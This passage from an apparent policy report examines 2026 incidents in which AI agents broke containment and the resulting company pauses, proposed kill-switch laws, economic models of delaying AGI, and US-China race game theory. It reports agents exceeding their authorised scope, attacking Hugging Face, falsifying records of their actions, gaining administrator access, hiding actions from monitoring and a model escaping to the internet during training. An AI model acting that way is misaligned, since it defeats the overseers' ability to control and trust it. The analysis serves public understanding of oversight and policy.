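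Breaches at four companies in one year suggest that the problem lies more in how the industry trains and tests agents than in one firm's carelessness. The cluster may partly reflect a more thorough search, since companies had a strong reason to check their records after July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review led it to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of that activity may have been much milder than a break-in. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* describes one case in which agents collecting data from US government websites went beyond their tasks and found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site.

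Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, developers also have to align agents so that they are less inclined to break out, and alignment is much harder to test than a firewall.

### Why this is not yet permanent loss of control

Permanently losing control of an AI would take much more than a break-in. The AI would have to keep running after its developer tried to switch it off, on computers that nobody could find or disconnect, with a continuing supply of money or hardware. The July agents depended on OpenAI's computers. Many stopped on 12 July when their test runs ended, and OpenAI began shutting down the remaining tests on the day of its alarm.

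This roughly fits an earlier assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to PulseAugur's *METR* (2026), an automated summary, the report concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments (unauthorised operations) but could not have sustained them against serious countermeasures.

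The missing safeguards also make the July attack weaker evidence about products in public use. When OpenAI repeated the test with the software and instructions that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The effect of such a drop on a group attack is hard to predict because the agents influenced one another, and some dropped their objections when another agent told them to go ahead. A hundredfold drop would reduce 700 attackers to seven if agents acted independently, but those seven might have recruited others or achieved nothing.

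More worryingly, agents tried to falsify the records of their actions, and succeeded in places in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An AI trying to escape permanently would need both concealment and this kind of access, though these agents used them to pursue a test score.

The absence of a permanent loss so far is weak reassurance. If n independent incidents have all ended safely, the highest risk per incident that is consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is

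p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 100 incidents have caused no permanent loss, the 95% upper bound on the risk per incident is about 3%. At that rate, the chance of at least one permanent loss in the next 100 incidents would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. The same record is also consistent with zero risk. It is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones, and future models will be more capable. The case for a serious risk of permanent loss therefore has to rest partly on expectations about those models.

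### What the companies paused

OpenAI paused some training in August because of both the attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have hacking abilities that the company classes as critical, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, on the latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

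The September pause has also ended. It began after a research model gained limited internet access during training on 20 September and consulted a public chatbot. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, after fixing weaknesses that its agents found when asked to try to escape. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. It now trains its frontier models on stored web pages, without internet access.

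In late September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic had already disclosed its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and Mark Zuckerberg spoke of a delay at Meta in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In November, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) describes the decision as proactive.

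| Date in 2026 | Decided by | Trigger | Scope and length | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, two weeks | Investigators studied the attack but not the planned repairs |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | The same | Largest planned reinforcement learning run, several weeks | The same |
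| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Alignment and security concerns | Higher-risk training environments, several weeks, and external hacking tests | None known |
| Disclosed by 15 September | Meta | Safety and security concerns | Launch of a Muse model, length not announced | None known |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Model reached the internet during training | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, 11 days | None known; OpenAI's own agents tested the defences |
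| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | Model exceeded its authorised scope in tests | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, no end date reported | None known |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | No incident; time to protect weights and improve alignment | Pretraining of the next model, at least six weeks, from November to January | Embedded evaluators may be able to check |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Filters against misuse need improvement | General release of new frontier models, until the filters improve | Embedded evaluators may be able to check |

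Outsiders could verify very little of this. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without an explicit note. They also admit that fear of deterring companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgement calls while drafting, which is a good reason not to let access depend on a company's goodwill. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, suggested making such investigations compulsory for incidents above some level of severity, with the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have.

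METR wants independent researchers to trace misbehaviour to its causes and judge whether a developer's remedies address them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it could easily have outlasted either of OpenAI's pauses. In October, METR and Redwood disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

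Anthropic's delay is hard to check for a different reason. When a company announces a delay to a private schedule, the public cannot tell whether it would have been ready to start on the earlier date. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic, with access like that of employees, could presumably find out.

### Weaker promises and rival releases

Anthropic's safety policy used to require it to weaken a dangerous model or postpone its release if the right safeguards were not ready. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) reports that in February 2025, Amodei held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet while staff tested whether it could help someone make biological weapons. After nearly a week, they decided it was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

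A year later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei now says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, the new policy would seldom require a pause, and the November delay went beyond what Anthropic had promised.

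OpenAI has a similar escape clause. It said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. OpenAI has also promised to slow or stop work that it cannot make safe enough, though it decides for itself what counts as safe enough. It presents the August pause as an example of keeping this promise.

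OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models during its pauses. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold. During the September pause, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. Developers must have done most of the work on these models before the pauses began, so the releases don't show that anybody sped up to take advantage.

The pauses did not stop the companies from releasing models. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had continued to release new models in recent months, including updates to its most advanced ones. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google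 DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities.

### Whether voluntary restraint is enough

An opponent of new laws can fairly say that companies stopped when they saw danger, without a new law requiring it. Anthropic even slowed down when nothing had gone wrong. The companies also made real sacrifices. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, and Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

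Some evidence also suggests that caution spreads among companies. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy one another's safety practices because recruits and customers reward them. Anthropic took its most capable models off the internet during training, and OpenAI announced a similar change two weeks later, according to Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026). Investors did not seem to mind the November delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading cannot show why, however, and Amodei had also asked Congress to bind his competitors.

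The case for a law starts with the fact that the pauses were short and the developer decided when to end them. OpenAI judged in August that it was safe to restart its largest run, and 23 days later a model escaped again. Under the company's new rules, staff were expected to pause a run if they could not dismiss a serious alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. Infobae reports that the monitors detected the September escape within 15 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports in its headline that the kill switch failed. Still, detection within 15 minutes is a great improvement on the spring, when agents went undetected or misunderstood for weeks, so the August work probably helped.

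Companies that paused also say that competition makes restraint expensive. OpenAI cited a "real competitive cost" in NDTV Profit's report but gave no figure there, and Anthropic has not publicly quantified its "costly delays". Even so, a company that bears the whole cost of a pause, while everyone shares the safety benefit, will tend to pause for less time than the public would want. Anews reports that OpenAI used this cost to argue for common standards.

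On balance, the record more clearly supports a law that makes stopping possible and checkable than it supports a ban. Two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed one such law, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to be able to slow or shut down their most advanced systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Disobeying a shutdown order would carry a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

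The bill would address the failure in September, when staff had a warning but did not stop the run quickly. It would also require companies to report certain incidents and preserve evidence. But it generally applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The main model in the July attack was for internal use only and earned nothing from customers, so the drafters would need to ensure the revenue test did not exclude models like it.

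The public hears about pauses that companies announce, but rarely about occasions when staff saw a comparable danger and carried on. Embedded evaluators could help show whether voluntary restraint works by counting both, and by recording whether a company set its conditions for restarting in advance and met them. If companies nearly always stopped, even when a rival was about to overtake them, a law would add little for those companies, though it might still matter for others. If they stopped mainly when they had a comfortable lead or bad publicity, voluntary promises would be least reliable when competition was close and restraint was most needed.

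Anthropic has said it will extend its delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. An extension would be strong evidence of restraint if Anthropic lost its lead as a result. Ending the delay in January would be hard to interpret unless the evaluators could say publicly whether the safety work was finished.

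## Models of whether delay is worth its cost

Delaying AGI makes people wait longer for its benefits, even if every safety measure works. The delay may also lower the chance of a catastrophe, but only if researchers use the time to make AI easier to control or governments use it to prepare. Economists and philosophers have modeled this tradeoff, and their results range from building superintelligence as soon as possible to spreading a new technology through the economy over nearly 60 years. The models differ mainly in whose lives they count and how quickly they assume the danger falls during a delay.

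### A break-even calculation

About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose AGI would have prevented half of those deaths. A year's delay then costs the lives of 0.375% of the present population, while a catastrophe that killed everyone would cost all of them. If the delay lowers the chance of that catastrophe by d percentage points, it saves more lives than it costs, on average, when

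d > 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375

or about 0.4 percentage points. If Anthropic's six-week delay held up AGI by six weeks, it would need to lower the risk by only 0.04 points.

Whether a year of work can achieve the required cut depends on how large the risk is. The median researcher in AI Impacts' latest survey put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 10%. A year's delay would have to bring that down to about 9.6%, which seems modest. If the risk is 1%, the same delay has to remove more than a third of it, and if the risk is below 0.375%, even eliminating it would not justify a year's delay. People who value lives in the same way can therefore still disagree about delay because they estimate the risk differently.

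The assumption that AGI would prevent half of deaths is a guess. If it would prevent only a tenth, the break-even point falls to 0.075 percentage points. Cures would also arrive gradually, but this matters less than it seems, because a year's delay would push back every cure by a year. AGI prevents deaths only if it doesn't cause the catastrophe, which lowers the break-even point slightly when the risk is 10% and by three-quarters when it is 75%. A more serious problem is that the calculation counts only deaths. It leaves out the relief from illness and poverty that delay would postpone, and it would count an AI that took power but left everyone alive as harmless.

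### Future generations, life-years and idle pauses

The calculation also counts human extinction as only 8 billion deaths. If future people count too, extinction is much worse, and a smaller cut in risk justifies a year's delay. Suppose 80 billion more people will live if humanity survives. Extinction then means the loss of 88 billion lives, 11 times as many, and the break-even point falls to 0.03 points.

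The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this reasoning much further in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated how many people could live in the parts of the universe humanity might settle, and found that every year of delay wastes an enormous number of potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay uses up a tiny fraction of the time available, while extinction loses all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

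That figure leaves out other threats to humanity during the delay. If nuclear war, engineered pandemics and similar dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would end them, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points, even for someone who cares only about the distant future. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs AI against such background dangers. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

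Counting years of life instead of lives can move the break-even point either way. Most people who die in a given year are old. If AGI would give each person it saved another ten years, and the average living person has 40 years left, a year's delay would lose 0.0375 years of life per person, while a catastrophe would take 40. The break-even point would fall to about 0.09 points. But if AGI could reverse ageing, an 80-year-old who died during the delay would lose as many years as a child. The break-even point would then return to about 0.4 points, or approach 0.75 if AGI could prevent nearly all deaths.

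All these figures assume that somebody uses the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that stops improving its models for 12 months. Gan's figures imply that if the company uses all its computing to serve customers, the pause removes about 40% of the later danger, because staff still learn something from watching the models at work. If the company moves the computing from capability research to safety research, the pause removes about 89%. Gan built the scenario on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development continues at full speed. He does not present the results as estimates. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

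The contrast still matters for drafting a law because alignment researchers test many of their methods by training and modifying large models, which the Sanders and Casar pause would forbid. Exempting supervised safety experiments would probably make the pause considerably more valuable.

### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

Twenty-three years after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom set future generations aside and asked what would be best for people alive today. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence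 kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%.

That result depends almost entirely on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Comparing average lifespans also leaves out people's aversion to risk. As Bostrom acknowledges, few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. The 97% figure also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but Congress's options include building it later.

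Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. People die at a rate m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ afterwards, and safety work makes the risk of catastrophe decline at a rate r. Life expectancy is highest if the world waits until the remaining risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Bostrom assumes people have 40 years left to live on average, so he sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and the formula gives a threshold of 19%. The world should then launch at once if the risk is 10%, but wait about nine years if it is 50%. If safety work removes half the remaining risk each year, the threshold falls to 3.4%, and a 10% risk justifies waiting about 19 months. Very slow safety progress also favours an early launch, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

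The model's weak point is its 2.5% annual death rate. This rate gives the right average lifespan, but the model holds it constant, whereas about 0.75% of people will actually die in the coming year and the rate will rise as they age. For a short delay, the model therefore counts more than three times as many deaths as would occur. Using 0.75% instead lowers the threshold for a risk that shrinks by a tenth a year from 19% to 6%. A 10% risk would then justify waiting nearly five years instead of not waiting at all. Bostrom's general finding that the best delays are usually short, often a few years at most, still holds after this correction, but his case for launching immediately at moderate levels of risk does not.

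He also expects the best time for a pause to be late. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research, so progress should be rapid for some months before it slows. Bostrom's advice is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely. He doesn't endorse any particular policy, but this reasoning favours Amodei's waiting period, which would begin when a new model was ready, over the Sanders and Casar pause, which would start as soon as the bill became law.

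A late pause works only if somebody recognises the right moment and stops. That is a large assumption, because OpenAI's staff took weeks to understand what their agents were doing before the attack on Hugging Face. If the dangerous period were short and developers noticed it late, a pause that started too early would be better than none.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has angered some of Bostrom's readers. He calculates that older people should favour an earlier launch because they have less time to wait. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he worries instead that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He describes Bostrom's position as accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the forum LessWrong predicted that people would quote the calculation as support for acceleration even though it assumes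 away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the paper's narrow view as correct all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. In his introduction to the forum version, he explains that he had also planned to analyse the interests of future generations but left that out to keep the length down. His own earlier paper shows that including those interests can reverse the answer.

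### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that they value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year therefore carries an expected loss of 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's. That is less than the 10% gain, so it is worth doing. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain.

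How soon they reach that point depends on risk aversion, which Jones measures with a coefficient for how quickly extra money matters less as people get richer. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of income adds the same benefit. Society would run the AI for 40 years, consumption would rise 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would be one in three. At a coefficient of 2, society would stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, each year of running the AI would bring a 12% loss and a 10% gain, so nobody should run it at all.

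Jones then asks what one-off risk of extinction society should accept to get the AI, with and without medical advances that halve death rates.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, growth of 10% a year only | Highest acceptable risk, death rates halved as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If the risk is 10%, a society with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 should refuse an AI that makes it rich but accept one that also doubles life expectancy. Even infinite wealth would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much money can improve anyone's life. Longer life has no such limit in the model. The case for accepting a large risk from AI therefore rests mostly on medicine, and economic growth adds little unless people are unusually tolerant of risk.

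One of Jones's results seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*, but it compares building AI now with never building it. When he gives future people almost as much weight as present ones and assumes that AI halves death rates, the highest acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. If society could build the same AI more safely a few years later, nearly all those generations would still get their longer lives. Jones says it may be best to wait until nobody can lower the risk any further. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* extends his model to pauses. A coding error made it miss some cases in which pausing was best, and Houlden announced the correction in August 2025.

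### Waiting to learn

Delay might also help people find out how dangerous a technology is before they depend on it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that makes the economy grow faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. In its example, the chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. When it does, half the industries that have adopted the technology cannot switch back to the old one. The estimated chance of a disaster falls the longer none occurs, reaching about 8% after 20 years.

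The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology slowly, starting with the industries where it could do least damage, and to speed up as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. Adoption is slower for the better technology because a more capable system does more damage when people misuse it, and because a short wait barely reduces the value of its large long-run benefits. When damages are small, it is instead best to adopt a technology faster if it adds more to growth.

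Without regulation, companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that vary by industry, or banning AI from the most sensitive industries until a set date. Because both policies would govern the use of AI but not its development, neither would prevent an attack during testing, like the one on Hugging Face.

The 40 years also depend on the assumption that people learn about the dangers at the same rate however little they use the technology. If they learn mainly from experience, nobody will learn how AI fails in hospitals while it is kept out of them. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both over time and through use. In its model, a regulator cannot see everything a company knows and suspects that the company cares too little about harm to others. The policy with the best guaranteed result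 is a cap on how far the company may scale up by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The company can still go slower than the cap if it learns something alarming.

They also prove that, among the policies with that guarantee, only the adjustable cap gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later. This matters in the US because one Congress cannot bind the next. OpenAI's proposed capability thresholds are closer to such a cap than a fixed wait of 60 or 90 days is, since they respond to evidence. But the proof assumes that the regulator can work out the best pace given what it knows, and a new federal department might struggle to do that.

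A regulator may also be unable to limit both danger and delay. In Gan's scenario, the most capable model is 57 times too dangerous to meet a limit of about 5% a month on the industry's risk of catastrophe. Even if the company put all its computing into safety, it would need at least 17 months to close that gap. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, it would need 34 months, but a deadline that allows 12 months of delay leaves only 30. A law therefore has to specify whether a pause ends on a fixed date, even if AI is still dangerous, or continues until AI is safe, however long that takes.

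### Whether progress would jump after a pause

Critics of a pause often argue that chips and methods would keep improving while training stopped, so developers could make several years of progress at once when the pause ended. Bostrom lists this among 14 ways a pause might backfire, and adds that people would have had no chance to adapt to the intermediate systems.

The size of the jump depends on how long the pause lasts. Gan assumes that a company's computing doubles every six months, or quadruples each year. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, a developer coming out of a one-year pause has 12 times as much effective computing as when it stopped. That step would be large but familiar, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much computing to train as GPT-3. After a five-year pause at the same rates, the factor is about 250,000, a larger step than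 anyone has experienced.

Those figures are probably too high, because developers discover better methods partly by training large models, and companies buy fewer chips when they have no new models to sell. The objection is also weaker because, without a pause, the same chips and methods would have existed by the same date, and developers would already have been using them. After a pause, developers could catch up with where they would have been, but it is hard to see how they would get ahead of it. They would progress faster while catching up, though, and could pass through several generations of models in a few months, with less time to notice a dangerous trait in one before training the next.

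A law can deal with this by controlling how the pause ends. It could raise a computing threshold in steps, or require a test or a waiting period before each larger model. The objection is therefore much stronger against a pause that just expires than against one followed by limits on how fast models can grow. A competent department could use the approvals in the Sanders and Casar bill to slow that growth.

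In Gan's model, the computing that accumulates during a pause becomes an advantage. Before the pause, the company uses half its computing for capability research. A year later it has four times as much, so it can follow the original schedule with an eighth and use the rest for safety. A company that spent a year entirely on safety research and then developed at full speed would face an 8% chance of catastrophe in this scenario, even if safety research were about 30% less productive than Gan assumes. But its customers would get nothing for two and a half years and lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, seven and a half months of it would meet his risk ceiling, and customers would lose 4.1%. A company is unlikely to accept even the shorter pause unless its competitors have to do the same, but Gan assumes that it obeys.

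The accumulation objection is harder to answer for a pause of a decade or more. Bostrom points out that a pause might last until people could run dangerous models on home computers, where no government could control them. Limits on chips alone would not stop methods from improving, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restricting research as well, with a halt lasting decades. It concedes that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but argues that this might not be long enough.

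### Preventing AGI altogether

A prohibition needs a different defence from a delay, because it gives up AGI's benefits for as long as it lasts. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues for a prohibition. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. He would let developers build systems with one or two of these properties, but would use hard caps on computing and strict liability to stop them from combining all three. He calls the permitted systems Tool AI and expects them to transform medicine and science while people stay in charge.

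One objection to a permanent ban is that people would keep dying whom AGI could have saved, even after researchers knew how to make it safe. A ban that removed a 10% risk of killing everyone would save 10% of present people on average. If 0.375% of present people also died each year for lack of AGI, those deaths would exceed the lives saved after about 27 years. But if Tool AI could prevent three-quarters of those deaths, the annual loss would fall to about 0.09%, and it would take more than a century for the deaths to exceed the lives saved. The case for a permanent ban therefore depends heavily on how much of AGI's medical value narrower tools could provide.

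There is some reason to think they could provide a good part of it. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system, predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person and has no general abilities. New drugs also have to go through long clinical trials, however well they are designed. But the companies now get much of their scientific work from general models, and nobody knows whether separate tools could replace a system that plans a whole research programme. Aguirre's rule may also be hard to enforce. The agents that attacked Hugging Face already combined general ability with a good deal of independence, so a strict version of the rule might cover existing systems.

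Aguirre would still see a case for a ban if safety were solved. He argues that an AGI that did exactly what its owners wanted could still concentrate power in a few companies, replace most workers and push rival countries towards war. Someone who shares those fears has a reason to keep the ban after alignment researchers succeed, but someone who fears only loss of control could get the same protection from a pause with demanding conditions and give up less.

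Even strong supporters of prohibition usually leave open the possibility of lifting it. Aguirre allows that humanity might later deliberately choose to build more powerful systems, once it has the necessary science and institutions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence after a very long delay.

In practice, a prohibition therefore differs from a conditional pause in who has to act to lift it. Under a pause, an official can let developers proceed after judging that they have met the conditions, and companies will have every reason to press for that judgement early. Lifting a prohibition requires the agreement of both chambers of Congress and usually the president, so it is less likely to end too early but harder to end when it should. Bostrom worries about the second problem. If the people in charge are always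 healthy enough to wait a little longer, each group of leaders may leave the decision to the next. A prohibition is better only if ending the restriction too early is a bigger danger than never ending it, which is plausible for a system that might kill everyone but much less so for AGI that roughly matches people at office work.

### Time for workers to adjust

Someone who thinks catastrophe is impossible might still want AI to arrive more slowly, because people need time to change jobs. Acemoglu and Lensman include mass unemployment among the harms in their model. A working life lasts about 40 years, so roughly 2.5% of workers in a typical occupation retire each year. If AI removed half the jobs in an occupation over 20 years, employers could make the whole reduction by not replacing retirees. If it removed them over five years, employers would have to cut 10% of the original jobs each year,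 and about three-quarters of the cuts would be layoffs. Amodei predicts that half of entry-level office jobs will be gone within one to five years, which is at least that fast.

Layoffs do lasting damage to workers and can do the same to whole towns. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, 1993) found that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs at struggling companies had long-term earnings losses of about 25%. *The China Shock* (David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, 2016) found that places exposed to a surge of Chinese imports still had lower wages and higher unemployment at least a decade later.

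Economists have also shown that companies can automate too fast even when automation makes the country richer. In *Inefficient Automation* (2024), Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi model workers who need time to find new occupations and cannot borrow enough to live on while they search. Employers ignore that hardship, so a government that cannot fully relieve it should slow automation. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), by Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, similarly finds that a tax on robots makes sense while workers who are too old to retrain are still in their jobs, and that the best tax falls to zero once they have retired.

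This argument supports slower adoption for perhaps a generation, but not a permanent ban. It is also a weak reason to restrict the training of frontier models, since existing ones could replace many workers. Beraja and Zorzi's reason for slowing automation would largely disappear if Congress paid for generous wage insurance and retraining for people who lose their jobs.

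## Models of rivalry with China and of enforcement abroad

The main political objection to delay is that Chinese developers might continue during an American pause and build AGI first. Congress can stop American companies from training more capable models, but it has no power over Chinese companies. If China built AGI first, Americans would have given up some of AI's benefits and would still face its dangers, from systems that the Chinese Communist Party could use for surveillance and war. Even people who think AI's dangers are serious have reason to consider this objection.

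Chinese developers also seem to take fewer precautions. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a company paper on competition with China, reports that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. When US government testers used a common jailbreaking technique (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards), a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

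President Trump's version of the objection rules out any slowdown. He responded to Amodei's proposal in September with "whoever wins AI wins," according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Amodei wants to slow AI development, but he shares part of the objection. In November, he called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026) reports that he told CBS News the hardest dilemma was that China might refuse to slow down when Western companies did. He would therefore combine slower development with measures to hold China back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection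 against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model.

Anthropic would profit from some of these measures. It competes with Chinese open-source models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

### When racing pays

Whether a country should race depends on what its rival does and how dangerous racing is. Suppose the United States and China can each race or hold back. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each of them, winning alone is worth 12, and a catastrophe costs both of them 100. If China holds back and racing carries a probability p of catastrophe, the United States gains by racing only when

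12(1 − p) − 100p > 10

This is true when p is below 2/112, or about 1.8%. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. At either level, even a government that cared only about its own country would prefer mutual restraint to winning alone.

China might not hold back, though. Suppose that losing safely is worth 0, that one country racing alone brings a 5% risk of catastrophe, and that two racing against each other cut more corners and bring an 8% risk, with an even chance of winning. The average results for the United States are then:

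| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 | −5 |
| **US races** | 6.4 | −2.5 |

The best American choice is to do whatever China does, a situation game theorists call a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint can last because neither country gains by breaking it, but a race that both would rather avoid can also last. If the risk were only 1% regardless of how many countries raced, each country would do better by racing, whatever the other did. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone would not stop either country from racing.

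With the numbers in the table, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 41% chance that China will too. That threshold depends heavily on how bad losing the race would be. If a safe Chinese victory counted as −50, half as bad as a catastrophe, the threshold would rise to 88%. Two people who agree on the risk of losing control of AI can therefore still disagree about a pause, because one fears Chinese domination more.

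### What the published models add

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this sort of competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. The winner's caution determines the chance of disaster. When the teams can see how capable the others are, the chance that the winner avoids disaster is

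Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. Here Δ is the leader's advantage as a fraction of what full caution would cost, and e is the enmity between the teams. Enmity runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind losing, to 1, when losing is as bad as disaster.

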